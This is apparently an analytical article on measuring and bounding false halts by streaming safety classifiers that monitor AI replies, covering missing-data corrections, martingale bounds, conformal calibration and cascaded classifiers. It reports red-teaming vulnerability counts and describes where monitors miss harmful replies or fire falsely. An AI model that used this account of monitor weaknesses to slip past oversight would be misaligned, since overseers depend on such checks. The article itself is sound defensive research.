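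Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that the decision to verify depends only on the test result, so verified patients with a given result are representative of everyone with that result. Of the 37 verified positives, 26 had cancer, so about 47 of all 67 positives should have it. Of the 51 verified negatives, 7 had cancer, so about 114 of all 833 negatives should have it. The corrected sensitivity is 47/(47 + 114), or 29 per cent.

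Harel and Zhou treat the unverified diagnoses as missing data and fill them in by multiple imputation, pooling ten completed data sets with Rubin's rules. They originally reported a sensitivity of about 71 per cent for the diaphanography study, far from the Begg–Greenes figure. In *Correction* (2008), they traced this to a programming error that summed columns instead of rows. The corrected values are 29 to 30 per cent, so the two methods agree.

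In their simulations, multiple imputation still had an advantage in small studies. With 50 patients and a true sensitivity of 90 per cent, the Begg–Greenes 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 56 per cent of the time. For the best imputation method, the figure was 94 per cent, although its estimates were slightly too low on average.

In a moderation log the pattern is reversed and more extreme, because only the negatives finish. The diaphanography study verified just 51 negatives, but they made the correction possible. When no positives finish, Begg and Greenes's formula cannot be used, because the share of halted replies that are harmful becomes 0/0. Van Buuren's textbook (section 12.3, *Other applications*) advises using the method only when the missing-data mechanism is known and simple. A fixed threshold is both, but the method still fails for lack of overlap.

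In a hypothetical log of 100,000 replies, the classifier halts 1,000, and an audit finds that 198 of the other 99,000 (0.2 per cent) are harmful. The log doesn't show how many of the halts were correct, so the classifier could have caught anywhere from none of the harmful replies, if every halt was wrong, to 83 per cent of them (1,000 of 1,198), if every halt was right.

### Imputing labels to test a classifier

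In April 2025, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, published a method for estimating a classifier's performance when some test labels are missing. It imputes only the labels, so applying it to halted replies requires a probability of harm for each one but no generated text. It has four steps:

1. For each case without a label, estimate the probability that the label is positive.
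2. Draw a label at random with that probability.
3. Calculate the metric of interest, such as precision or recall, as though all the labels were real.
4. Repeat many times and report the spread of results.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity. Dervovic and Cashmore also prove that the spread is approximately normal for common metrics, so a formula can replace the random draws. They considered reporting only the best and worst possible values, which assume that the classifier was right about every unlabelled case or wrong about every one, but found the ranges too wide to be useful.

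The tests of the method used six public data sets, including records of bank marketing, credit and diabetes. Each run hid 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, estimated each metric and compared the estimate with the value from the full labels. Some runs hid labels at random. Others set the share of positives among the hidden labels at between 10 and 90 per cent, which made the labels missing not at random. The comparison method ignored the unlabelled cases and resampled the rest.

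When the researchers hid 30 per cent of labels at random, the average error in estimated accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 when they ignored the unlabelled cases. That result depended on calibrated probabilities, and the error rose to 7.5 points when they gave every unlabelled case a probability of one half.

Results were worse when labels were missing not at random. The method still outperformed the simpler alternative on most metrics, but by a smaller margin, and it did worse on recall. When only 10 or 20 per cent of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrated probabilities were too high, and they predicted the spread for precision less accurately than crude guesses did.

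Halted replies are a harder case than any in these experiments, where at least 70 per cent of the test labels were always available and the hidden ones fell on both sides of the classifier's threshold. In a moderation log, every label above the threshold is missing. Precision is the share of halts that were correct, so it would have to be estimated entirely from imputed labels. If the imputation model gave each of 1,000 halted replies an 80 per cent chance of being harmful, the method would put precision between about 77.5 and 82.5 per cent, a narrow range that reflects only the random draws. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their result still holds with some error in the probabilities if the errors average out, but probabilities that are too high for every halted reply would shift the whole range upward.

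### Two models for data missing not at random

If the missing labels may differ systematically from the observed ones, the analyst has to model the difference. Let *L* be 1 for a harmful reply and *M* be 1 if its label is missing, and take all probabilities as conditional on the logged text. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, set out the two standard ways to split the joint distribution:

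- A *selection model* uses *P*(*L*) · *P*(*M* | *L*). It describes how common harm is overall, then how the label affects the chance of going missing.
- A *pattern-mixture model* uses *P*(*M*) · *P*(*L* | *M*). It describes how many labels are missing, then how common harm is in the missing and observed groups.

For the lock replies, the selection model and the pattern-mixture model describe the same 100 people in different ways. The selection model starts from a harm rate of 20 per cent, with half of the harmful labels and a tenth of the safe ones missing. The pattern-mixture model starts from the 18 per cent of labels that are missing, with harm rates of 56 per cent among the missing and 12 per cent among the observed.

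The selection model and the pattern-mixture model give the same odds ratio. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the selection model, the odds that a label is missing are 1 for harmful replies and 1/9 for safe ones, a ratio of 9. In the pattern-mixture model, the odds of harm are 10/8 among replies with missing labels and 10/72 among those with observed labels, also a ratio of 9. By Bayes' rule, the two ratios always match. Statisticians often use the logarithm of this ratio, here 2.2, because it can be added to or subtracted from the log-odds of harm.

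Pattern-mixture models make it easy to impute values as if the data were missing at random, then shift them by a chosen amount, *δ*. Van Buuren's section *3.8 Nonignorable missing data* illustrates this with made-up blood pressures. The chance that a reading is recorded rises from 65 per cent at a pressure of 100 to 100 per cent at 200, so the missing readings tend to be the low ones. They average 13 units less than the recorded readings, but the recorded average is only 1.6 units above the average for everyone, because 88 per cent of readings are present. The false-halt share is more sensitive to a shift, because none of the halted replies has an observed ending and the shift affects all of them.

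### How far the false-halt share could move

Suppose imputation gives every halted reply an 80 per cent chance of having been harmful, so the estimated false-halt share is 20 per cent. The odds of harm are 4, and the log-odds (using the natural logarithm) are 1.39. The table shows how the false-halt share changes if the true log-odds differ from the imputed ones by *δ*.

| Shift in the log-odds of harm (*δ*) | Harmful | False halts |
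|---|---|---|
| +1 | 91.6% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| −0.5 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| −1 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| −1.39 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −2 | 35.1% | 64.9% |

If an operator would loosen the threshold when half its halts were false, a shift of −1.39 would change its decision. Statisticians call finding this shift a *tipping-point analysis*. The operator then has to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

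The result can depend on how the individual probabilities of harm produce the 80 per cent average. Suppose instead that the imputation model is confident about each reply, giving some a 98 per cent chance of a safe ending and the rest a 2 per cent chance, with the same overall false-halt share of 20 per cent. Lowering each reply's log-odds of harm by 1 now raises the share only to 22.9 per cent, and raising it to half requires a shift of about −3.4. An analyst should therefore shift the individual probabilities rather than the average.

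If the classifier halted the replies using only logged text, their endings are missing at random. A nonzero *δ* can still be appropriate, because the imputed endings can be wrong. A substitute continuation model might refuse less often than the generator, or the judge might be too strict, and *δ* can represent either error. In the earlier audit, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent gave a false-halt share of 20 per cent when the true share was 12.5 per cent, which corresponds to a *δ* of +0.56. A continuation model that errs in the other direction could have an effect of similar size, so moderate shifts in both directions are worth considering.

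Van Buuren warns against sensitivity analyses that are not based on a plausible scenario. Assuming that everyone who left a trial died could overturn its result, but the analysis is uninformative if hardly any of them did. He prefers a carefully built imputation model to a poorly constructed sensitivity analysis. For halted replies, that means matching the generator and its settings before experimenting with *δ*.

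### Why the log cannot supply the shift

The observed data in the log can't determine *δ*. Molenberghs and colleagues prove that for every model in which data are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing values.

The reason is easy to see for a halted reply. The probability that a model assigns to its record in the log is

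*P*(text) · *P*(halt | text) · [*P*(*L* = 1 | text, halt) + *P*(*L* = 0 | text, halt)]

The two terms in brackets add up to 1 whatever the harm rate among halted replies. A model in which 80 per cent of halts were correct and one in which 50 per cent were correct therefore assign the same probability to the log. Collecting more halted replies wouldn't help distinguish the two models, because each new record would also contribute a factor of 1.

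Some selection models do appear to estimate the shift. The Heckman model, which economists use widely, assumes that the complete data follow a normal distribution and that the chance that a value is missing follows a particular curve. Under these assumptions, missing values on one side can explain why the observed values look lopsided. But the complete data might also be lopsided, with nothing unusual missing. Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that data can provide evidence about the mechanism only within a family of models the analyst has already assumed, and the data can't confirm the choice of family.

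### Ways to observe the missing endings

The simplest way to get the missing endings is to run a classifier in the background, record when it would have halted each reply, and let every reply continue. This gives a real ending for every flagged reply, but users also see all the harmful text the classifier would have stopped.

A service can avoid most of that exposure by testing a new classifier behind an existing one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses his experience with a company that made small loans to explain what such a comparison can reveal. Repayment records showed whether a model stricter than the loan officers was right to reject more loans, but there were no records for the extra loans a more lenient model would have approved, because the officers had never made them.

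Evaluators can likewise check the extra replies a new classifier would halt, but not the extra ones it would let continue, because the old classifier cut those off. If the old classifier halted 1,000 replies and the new one would have let 300 of them continue, anywhere from 0 to 300 could be harmful. D'Amour describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that the uncertainty is proportional to the number of such replies, and that a randomised trial of two live systems can reduce it.

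*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) also uses differences between decision-makers, since lenient ones reveal outcomes that strict ones hide. A service could create such differences by randomly assigning conversations to a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. Replies that score between the two would then finish in the 0.9 group, though those users would see more harmful text, and replies that score above 0.9 would still be cut off in both groups.

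#### Finishing a random few in private

A service can learn how flagged replies would have ended by continuing some of them in private. The user sees the usual halt, while the generator finishes the reply on the server and a judge labels it. If the service chooses 5 per cent of flagged replies at random, every flagged reply has a known chance of getting a label, which restores overlap. The choice also doesn't depend on the unseen text, so the missing labels are missing at random by design.

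The analyst can then use *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each labelled reply by 1 divided by its chance of selection. At 5 per cent, each one stands for 20 flagged replies. The service can also sample unevenly, perhaps taking 20 per cent of replies just above the threshold and 2 per cent of the rest, with weights of 5 and 50. This works as long as every flagged reply has some chance of selection.

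A small sample can be more informative than a large imputation. With 1,000 halts, a 5 per cent sample gives 50 real endings. If 10 are safe, the estimated false-halt share is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 31 per cent. This interval is wide, but it excludes the 40 per cent that a shift of −1 would produce. With 400 endings, it would narrow to about 16 to 24 per cent.

Finishing a small sample of halted replies takes little compute. If each has 300 tokens left, finishing 50 takes 15,000 tokens, while generating 100,000 replies of 400 tokens takes 40 million. Labelling the finished replies takes more work, especially if people do it, and they have to read whatever the generator writes. The service also has to store dangerous text that it would otherwise never have produced. If a reply sends emails or runs programs, the service can't let it continue without either allowing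 those actions or simulating their results.

#### Regenerating from saved prefixes

An operator that didn't plan ahead can have the generator continue the prefixes saved in its log. The new endings may differ from the ones that were cut off, but they come from the same distribution if the operator restores the original context and settings, so the estimated share of false halts across many replies will be right on average. This also works for replies that users stopped, and the operator can draw several endings for each prefix, which private finishing doesn't normally provide.

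The main drawback is storage. The operator has to log the full context of each reply, some of which users may want deleted, and keep old versions of the generator available. If it has retired the version that wrote a reply, it must use a substitute, and *δ* becomes uncertain again.

Neither method can supply a label that depends on the user. The generator can finish the instructions for opening the lock, but the text won't show whether the person who pressed stop was a burglar. For such labels, the operator needs more information about the user or must use a sensitivity analysis.

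#### Using the same judge for both groups

An operator who has recovered the endings might send them to human experts while an automated judge labels the ordinary replies. De Groot and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in an earlier study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who failed the test were due to have an X-ray, and those who passed were due to get a follow-up call after 7 to 10 days. That study combined the results as though the two checks were interchangeable.

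By chance, 181 patients who passed the test had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the study's results. They found that a pass ruled out a fracture less reliably than the study had reported, and that its reliability was below the required 97 per cent. A moderation audit can avoid this problem by sending halted and ordinary replies to the same judge in random order, without revealing which ones the classifier had stopped.

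## False halts when every token is checked

A simple model shows how the risk of a false halt adds up over many checks. Suppose a classifier has the same small chance *q* of a false alarm at each token, independent of what happens at the others. The chance that it halts a safe reply of *T* tokens is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ

If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging a token, and errors are independent, the chance of falsely halting a reply is about 1 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 9.5 per cent for 10,000 tokens.

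*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how a monitor that raised alarms at random would perform, as a baseline for real monitors. A real classifier's errors aren't independent, because consecutive prefixes differ by only one token, so a classifier that misreads one will probably misread the next. If errors come in runs of 20 tokens, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 affects only about 0.05 per cent of 1,000-token replies.

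The per-token error rate therefore doesn't determine how many safe replies a service halts. De Negri and colleagues instead limit the share of healthy replies that raise any alarm, and they choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Their monitors look for repetition loops rather than harmful text, but a moderation service can set its limit the same way.

The *false-halt rate* is the share of safe replies that the classifier halts. It differs from the false-halt share in the earlier audits, which is the share of halts that are false. If one reply in 100 is harmful, and a classifier halts every harmful reply and 1 per cent of the safe ones, its false-halt rate is 1 per cent but its false-halt share is about 50 per cent.

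### The bound for an exact harm probability

If the score is the exact harm probability, false halts don't accumulate as the reply gets longer. As shown earlier, the current harm probability *h*ₜ always equals its expected value after the next token. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*.

The usual example is a gambler in a fair game who starts with £1, can't borrow and stops on reaching £80. The gambler will get there at most one time in 80, however many bets it takes. If it happened more often, the average outcome would be more than £1 and the game wouldn't be fair. In the same way, a harm probability that starts at 1 per cent can reach 80 per cent in at most one reply in 80, whether the replies have 100 tokens or 10,000.

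Suppose the service halts a reply as soon as *h*ₜ reaches a threshold *c*, and let *b* be the share of all replies that would be harmful if finished. The limit on false halts follows in four steps:

1. At the moment of a halt, the chance that the finished reply would be harmful is at least *c*. Over many halts, at least a share *c* are correct and at most 1 − *c* are false.
2. For every harmful reply it halts, the service therefore halts at most (1 − *c*)/*c* safe ones.
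3. It can't halt more harmful replies than there are, so the safe replies it halts make up at most *b*(1 − *c*)/*c* of all replies.
4. Safe replies make up 1 − *b* of the total. Dividing by this gives

false-halt rate ≤ [(1 − *c*)/*c*] · [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

The second factor is the base odds of harm. With a base rate of 1 per cent and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 0.25 × 0.0101, or about 0.25 per cent, regardless of how long the replies are. In 100,000 replies, the service would halt all 1,000 harmful ones and at most 250 of the 99,000 safe ones.

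With an exact score, the service halts every harmful reply. Nothing is unseen after the last token, so the harm probability of a harmful reply must end at 1, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But it may not pass 0.8 until the last token, when the user has already read the whole reply.

The real false-halt rate is often well below the bound, because the harm probability tends to jump past the threshold rather than land on it. In the overdose example, the probability rose from 10 to 95 per cent when the reply announced instructions. Out of 1,900 replies, 200 might make the announcement, and 190 of those might go on to give the instructions. A service with a threshold of 0.8 would halt all 200, including 10 safe replies. Those 10 false halts are 0.6 per cent of the 1,710 safe replies, while the bound allows 2.8 per cent.

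### Where real scores fall short

The first step of the argument holds only if the score is accurate for the replies that the service halts. A classifier can be calibrated at every position and still not meet this condition. Suppose that at each position from 101 to 180, 25 replies in a large batch score 0.8 and the rest score close to 0. Twenty of the 25 are harmful, so the score of 0.8 is correct at every position. The 20 harmful replies are the same at every position, but the five safe ones are different each time, because their scores rise for only a single token. By position 180 the service has halted 20 harmful replies and 400 safe ones, so 95 per cent of its halts are false.

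An exact harm probability can't behave like this, because at most one in five of the replies that reach 0.8 would end safely. The classifier in the example doesn't distinguish a brief rise from a lasting one, so its errors add up over the 80 positions much as independent errors would.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in AI agents that carry out a task in several steps. After each step, a second model estimates the chance that the agent will succeed. *E-valuator* recalibrated these estimates on past runs and stopped an agent when the recalibrated estimate fell below a target α. This rule stopped more than a fraction α of the agents that would have succeeded.

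Repeated checks may not be the only reason. Even with exact probabilities, the bound above only limits this rule's false alarms to α/(1 − α) times the odds of failure, which can be more than α when agents fail often. But the experiment supports the researchers' warning that calibrating a score doesn't by itself control false alarms when the score is used repeatedly.

Estimating the harm probability by sampling completions is especially likely to cause false halts over many checks, because each check has a new, independent sampling error. In the earlier example with a true harm probability of 0.25, one check with 16 completions had a 2.7 per cent chance of reaching the threshold of 0.5. Over 20 such checks, the chance of reaching it at least once is 42 per cent. A service that samples completions live could avoid most of these false halts by drawing a second, larger set before it halts.

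Scores also move away from the harm probability when the training data contains too much harmful text or when the loss is minimized by a different quantity, as described earlier. One such quantity is a running maximum, which can't be a martingale unless it stays constant, because it never falls.

### Filtering tokens instead of halting

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for a system that replaces tokens instead of halting. At each step the generator draws a token, and a probe on its hidden states estimates the chance that the finished reply will be safe. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system rejects the token and draws up to 39 others. It uses the first one that passes, or the best of them if none does, so the user always gets a complete reply.

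The filter is designed to limit *unnecessary interventions*, in which it rejects a token of a reply that would have ended safely. A false halt occurs under the same condition, when a safe reply looks too dangerous at some point, so the result also applies to halting.

Their proof uses the ratio between two probabilities, the chance of seeing the text so far in a harmful reply to this prompt and the chance of seeing it in a safe one. The ratio starts at 1. A new token *v* multiplies it by *f*₁(*v*)/*f*₀(*v*), where *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the token's probabilities in harmful and safe replies that share the prefix. Averaged over safe replies, this multiplier is

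Σᵥ *f*₀(*v*) · *f*₁(*v*)/*f*₀(*v*) = Σᵥ *f*₁(*v*) = 1

so among safe replies the ratio is a martingale. A theorem from 1939, Ville's inequality, states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k*. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the current odds of harm divided by the odds at the start. For a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of a harmful reply, a harm probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 against starting odds of 1/99, which is a ratio of 396. At most one safe reply in 396 can get there, or 0.25 per cent. Averaging over the prompts of safe replies turns this into the bound derived above.

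#### Repairing the bound for estimated scores

The probe's estimates were poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, was between 0.13 and 0.20 on the three data sets tested. The training loss may have contributed to this error, because it gave unsafe replies more than twice the weight of safe ones. The probe was much better at ranking replies, with an AUC of about 0.94 or more in every quarter of the reply.

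Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold from data, using a method called *conformal risk control*. In terms of harm scores, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* safe replies that the generator wrote without interruption.
2. Record the highest score that each one reached at any token.
3. To keep the false-halt rate below α, set the threshold as low as possible while letting at most ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these highest scores exceed it. The brackets mean rounding down.

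With 860 safe replies and a target of 5 per cent, at most 42 may exceed the threshold. The method works for any score, even a badly calibrated one, because it counts whole replies and so accounts for all the checks at once. It requires only that the calibration replies and future safe replies be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The false-halt rate is then at most α on average over possible calibration sets.

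In the experiments, the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the target. But the service can miss harmful replies, which it never does with exact scores. If the score is poor, the threshold has to be lenient, and harmful replies get through. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge labelled safe at different targets, for prompts from two public data sets. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points.

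| Target for unnecessary interventions | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84 | 86 |
| 5% | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 92.5 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 95.0 |

The filter made no measurable difference at a target of 5 per cent. With an exact harm probability and a threshold of 0.8, a halting service could have stopped every harmful reply to the HH-RLHF prompts while halting at most 4.8 per cent of the safe replies.

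Poor detection probably explains only part of this gap. When the filter catches a harmful reply, it changes a token, and the new continuation may be harmful too. The filter can also make a safe reply unsafe, as it did in three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print, which were chosen to illustrate both successes and failures. Halting the reply avoids that risk but gives the user only a fragment.

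### One calibrated threshold or a sequential test

A single threshold uses only the highest score in a reply. The full sequence of scores could be more informative, since ten moderately high scores in a row may be stronger evidence of harm than one very high score. *Sequential tests* are designed to accumulate this kind of evidence while limiting false alarms at every step.

Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator method is a test of this kind. It uses the same ratio as the proof above, but calculates it from the verifier's scores rather than from the text. If the ratio were exact, stopping when it reached 1/α would keep the false alarm rate below α, by Ville's inequality. For a target of 5 per cent, the test would stop at a ratio of 20.

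The exact ratio is unknown, so e-valuator estimates it with a small classifier for each step, trained on a few hundred past runs. The estimated ratio isn't a true martingale, and when the researchers applied a version of Ville's threshold to it, false alarms exceeded the target on two of the three data sets in their main comparison. They recommend a calibrated threshold instead. Like Einbinder and colleagues, they record the highest value in each successful run, but they set the threshold high enough to keep the false-alarm rate within the target with high probability, not just on average.

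On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, e-valuator caught 78 per cent of the failing runs at a target of 40 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent. A calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught only 36 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was lower, at 12 per cent.

#### A direct comparison

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra complexity is worthwhile for safety monitoring. They gave four monitors the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold on the score, one calibrated to meet the target on average and the other to meet it with high probability. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with the fixed threshold 1/α and one with a calibrated threshold.

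One test used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and counted wrong answers as unsafe outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model wrote the solutions. A second test used FineHarm, with scores from a monitor that Li and colleagues had trained on the same data set. The third used conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, and Llama Guard scored each turn. *Power* is the share of unsafe outputs that a monitor catches.

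| Data | False alarms above the target | Highest power | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Fixed e-valuator, on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10% | Fixed e-valuator, at low targets | Single thresholds |
| FineHarm | None | Single thresholds, close to 100% | Single thresholds |
| Red-teaming conversations | None | Calibrated e-valuator | Single thresholds |

The fixed e-valuator had the highest power on MATH partly because it exceeded its limit on false alarms, a weakness Sadhuka and colleagues had identified. This happened at the two lowest targets, which are the closest to what a real service would want. Apart from that version, neither approach was consistently better at catching failures, and the quality of the score mattered more. No monitor caught more than 80 per cent of the unsafe red-teaming conversations, because Llama Guard wasn't trained for this task. When the researchers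 replaced the step checker on MATH with Mistral's own token probabilities, power at a target of about 30 per cent fell from over 90 per cent to around 50 per cent.

The difference in timing was clearer. On MATH, the single thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, much earlier than e-valuator. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each monitor catches. If e-valuator catches late failures that another monitor misses, those failures raise its average delay and make the other monitor look faster by comparison.

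Sadhuka and colleagues reported the opposite ranking on MATH, using different models. At a target of 30 per cent, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. The disagreement suggests the ranking depends on the scores. A service could reasonably start with a single calibrated threshold, which is simpler, and switch only if a sequential test did better on its own traffic.

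#### Calibrating for a real service

The false-halt targets in these experiments were 5 per cent or higher, which is far too high for ordinary traffic. If 1 per cent of replies are harmful, a service that halts all of them and 5 per cent of the safe ones makes 4,950 false halts and 1,000 correct ones in every 100,000 replies. At that base rate, halting at a likelihood ratio of 20 means halting when the exact probability of harm is only 17 per cent.

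Lower false-halt targets need more calibration data. To guarantee a false-halt rate of 0.25 per cent on average, a service needs at least 399 safe replies, and with exactly that many the threshold can't be below the highest score in the set. Guaranteeing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 1,197. A larger set would allow a threshold that depends less on a few extreme replies.

A moderation log can't supply these calibration replies directly, because it contains finished replies only where the classifier didn't halt them. Suppose the current threshold halts 2 per cent of safe replies, and the operator uses the safe replies that finished to set a new threshold for the same classifier, with a target of 1 per cent. The new threshold will halt 1 per cent of those replies as well as all the safe replies that the old one halted, so the false-halt rate will rise to about 3 per cent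 instead of falling to 1 per cent. Calibration therefore needs replies that were allowed to finish whatever their score, or weights that correct for the replies that were halted.

Even then, the guarantee covers only traffic like the calibration set. New users, a new generator or a popular new kind of question can change the scores of safe replies, and the threshold won't adjust by itself.

### The record of Anthropic's classifiers

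The best public record of a token-by-token classifier on real traffic comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues built the first prototype to be as hard to defeat as possible, but it was almost unusable because it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version for the same weapons topics had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent.

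They then built a system for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few refusals, this estimate is rough, and the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the chemical-weapons system by a method similar to conformal risk control, but without a formal guarantee. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and reply classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 points on longer exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Because they measured false positives for the whole system, the limits already accounted for the number of tokens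 checked.

#### Smoothing the scores

The newer system, by Cunningham and colleagues, handles brief errors with the smoothing described earlier, which averages 16 raw scores at a time during training. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −4, a single misread token scores 8, and the service halts above 0. Without smoothing, the misread token would halt the reply. With smoothing, the average rises only to −3.25. If the reply does turn harmful and every new token scores 8, the average passes 0 at the sixth token, so the halt comes five tokens later than it would without smoothing.

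In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average in fixed proportions. This gives recent tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

Smoothing would prevent most of the false halts in the example of 400 safe replies with one-token rises. It does little for a safe passage that the classifier wrongly flags from start to finish, such as a long explanation of how a poison works. De Negri and colleagues considered a similar rule, which raises an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row. When they required four in a row and readjusted the threshold to keep false alarms at 1 per cent, the share of first alarms that came before the failure hardly changed, going from 24, 24 and 43 per cent for the three probes they compared to 24, 20 and 43 per cent.

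#### Passing suspicious replies to a second classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also use a *cascade*. The probe checks every conversation at almost no cost, because it reads activations that the generator has already computed. When its score passes a fairly low threshold, the system calls a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

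If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the result is −0.6 and the reply continues. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore adds some computation but doesn't halt the reply, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks. The second classifier is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from the probe. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Like FreoStream's second check, the second classifier can't catch a harmful reply that the first stage never passes on.

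The system ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. In 100,000 queries, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 flags.

The following table compares this system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

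| System | Refusal rate | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The main benefit of the probe is that it uses little compute. The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it, and a single vulnerability is too few to show that it is harder to attack. The cascade also explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, because their own version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073 per cent. They had set its thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, much stricter than the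 limits in the earlier study, which may explain much of the difference.

#### Why a flag rate is not a false-halt rate

The improvement might also be larger than the two headline figures show, because they measure different things. The 0.38 points are an increase over a model without classifiers, so they exclude requests the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries that the system flagged, and it can include those requests.

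Neither figure is a false-halt rate, because a flag can be correct. But the flag rate sets an upper limit on false halts. If the system flags 50 queries in 100,000, it has halted between 0 and 50 safe replies, so the false-halt rate is at most about 0.05 per cent. If the score were an exact harm probability with a threshold of 0.8, at most 10 of those flags would be false on average. For a real classifier, someone has to label the flagged replies from the background run to find out how many were safe.

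The rate of false halts can also be much higher for some users than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose that 1 per cent of queries are about chemistry and that all 50 flags in 100,000 queries are on those. Chemistry students and teachers would then have 5 per cent of their chemistry queries flagged, a hundred times the overall rate. Calibrating a separate threshold for each subject would limit false halts for these users too, but it would require enough safe replies on each subject.

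## Halting now or reading on

A service that is unsure about a reply can wait and read more of it. Analysts of missing data can rarely wait for the missing values, but a generator usually produces the next sentence within about a second. The risk of waiting is that the next sentence may be harmful and the user may read it.

### The price of one more sentence

Suppose that a false halt has a loss of 1 and a harmful reply shown in full has a loss of 5. These numbers are made up, and only their ratio affects the decision. The prefix is harmless so far, but the probability that the full reply will be harmful is 0.4. Halting now is a mistake only if the reply would have been safe, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Letting the reply finish has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Halting is therefore better, as it is whenever the probability of harm is above 1/6.

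The service could also read one more sentence and then decide. Suppose that the sentence will move the harm probability to either 0.9 or 0.1. The new forecasts must average 0.4, so the chances are 37.5 per cent for the rise and 62.5 per cent for the fall. If the reply is harmful, the sentence shows the user 10 per cent of the harm. The expected cost of waiting has three parts:

- The sentence exposes harm worth 0.5 if the reply is harmful, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
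- If the forecast rises to 0.9, the service halts and is wrong one time in ten, which adds 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.04.
- If the forecast falls to 0.1, the service lets the reply finish and risks the remaining harm of 4.5, which adds 0.625 × 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.28.

The total is 0.52, so waiting is better than halting. If the sentence exposes 20 per cent of the harm instead, the total is 0.69 and halting is better.

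| Choice at a harm probability of 0.4 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let the reply finish | 2.00 |
| Wait, exposing 20% of the harm | 0.69 |
| Halt now | 0.60 |
| Wait, exposing 10% of the harm | 0.52 |
| Wait, with the sentence hidden from the user | 0.35 |

Waiting saves money only when the forecast falls. The service then accepts 0.5 in expected harm instead of 0.9 in expected false halts, and a 62.5 per cent chance of saving 0.4 is worth 0.25. When the forecast rises, the service halts one sentence late. If that sentence exposes a share *e* of the harm, the delay costs an expected 0.375 × 0.9 × 5*e*, or about 1.69*e*. Waiting is therefore better if *e* is below 0.25/1.69, or about 15 per cent.

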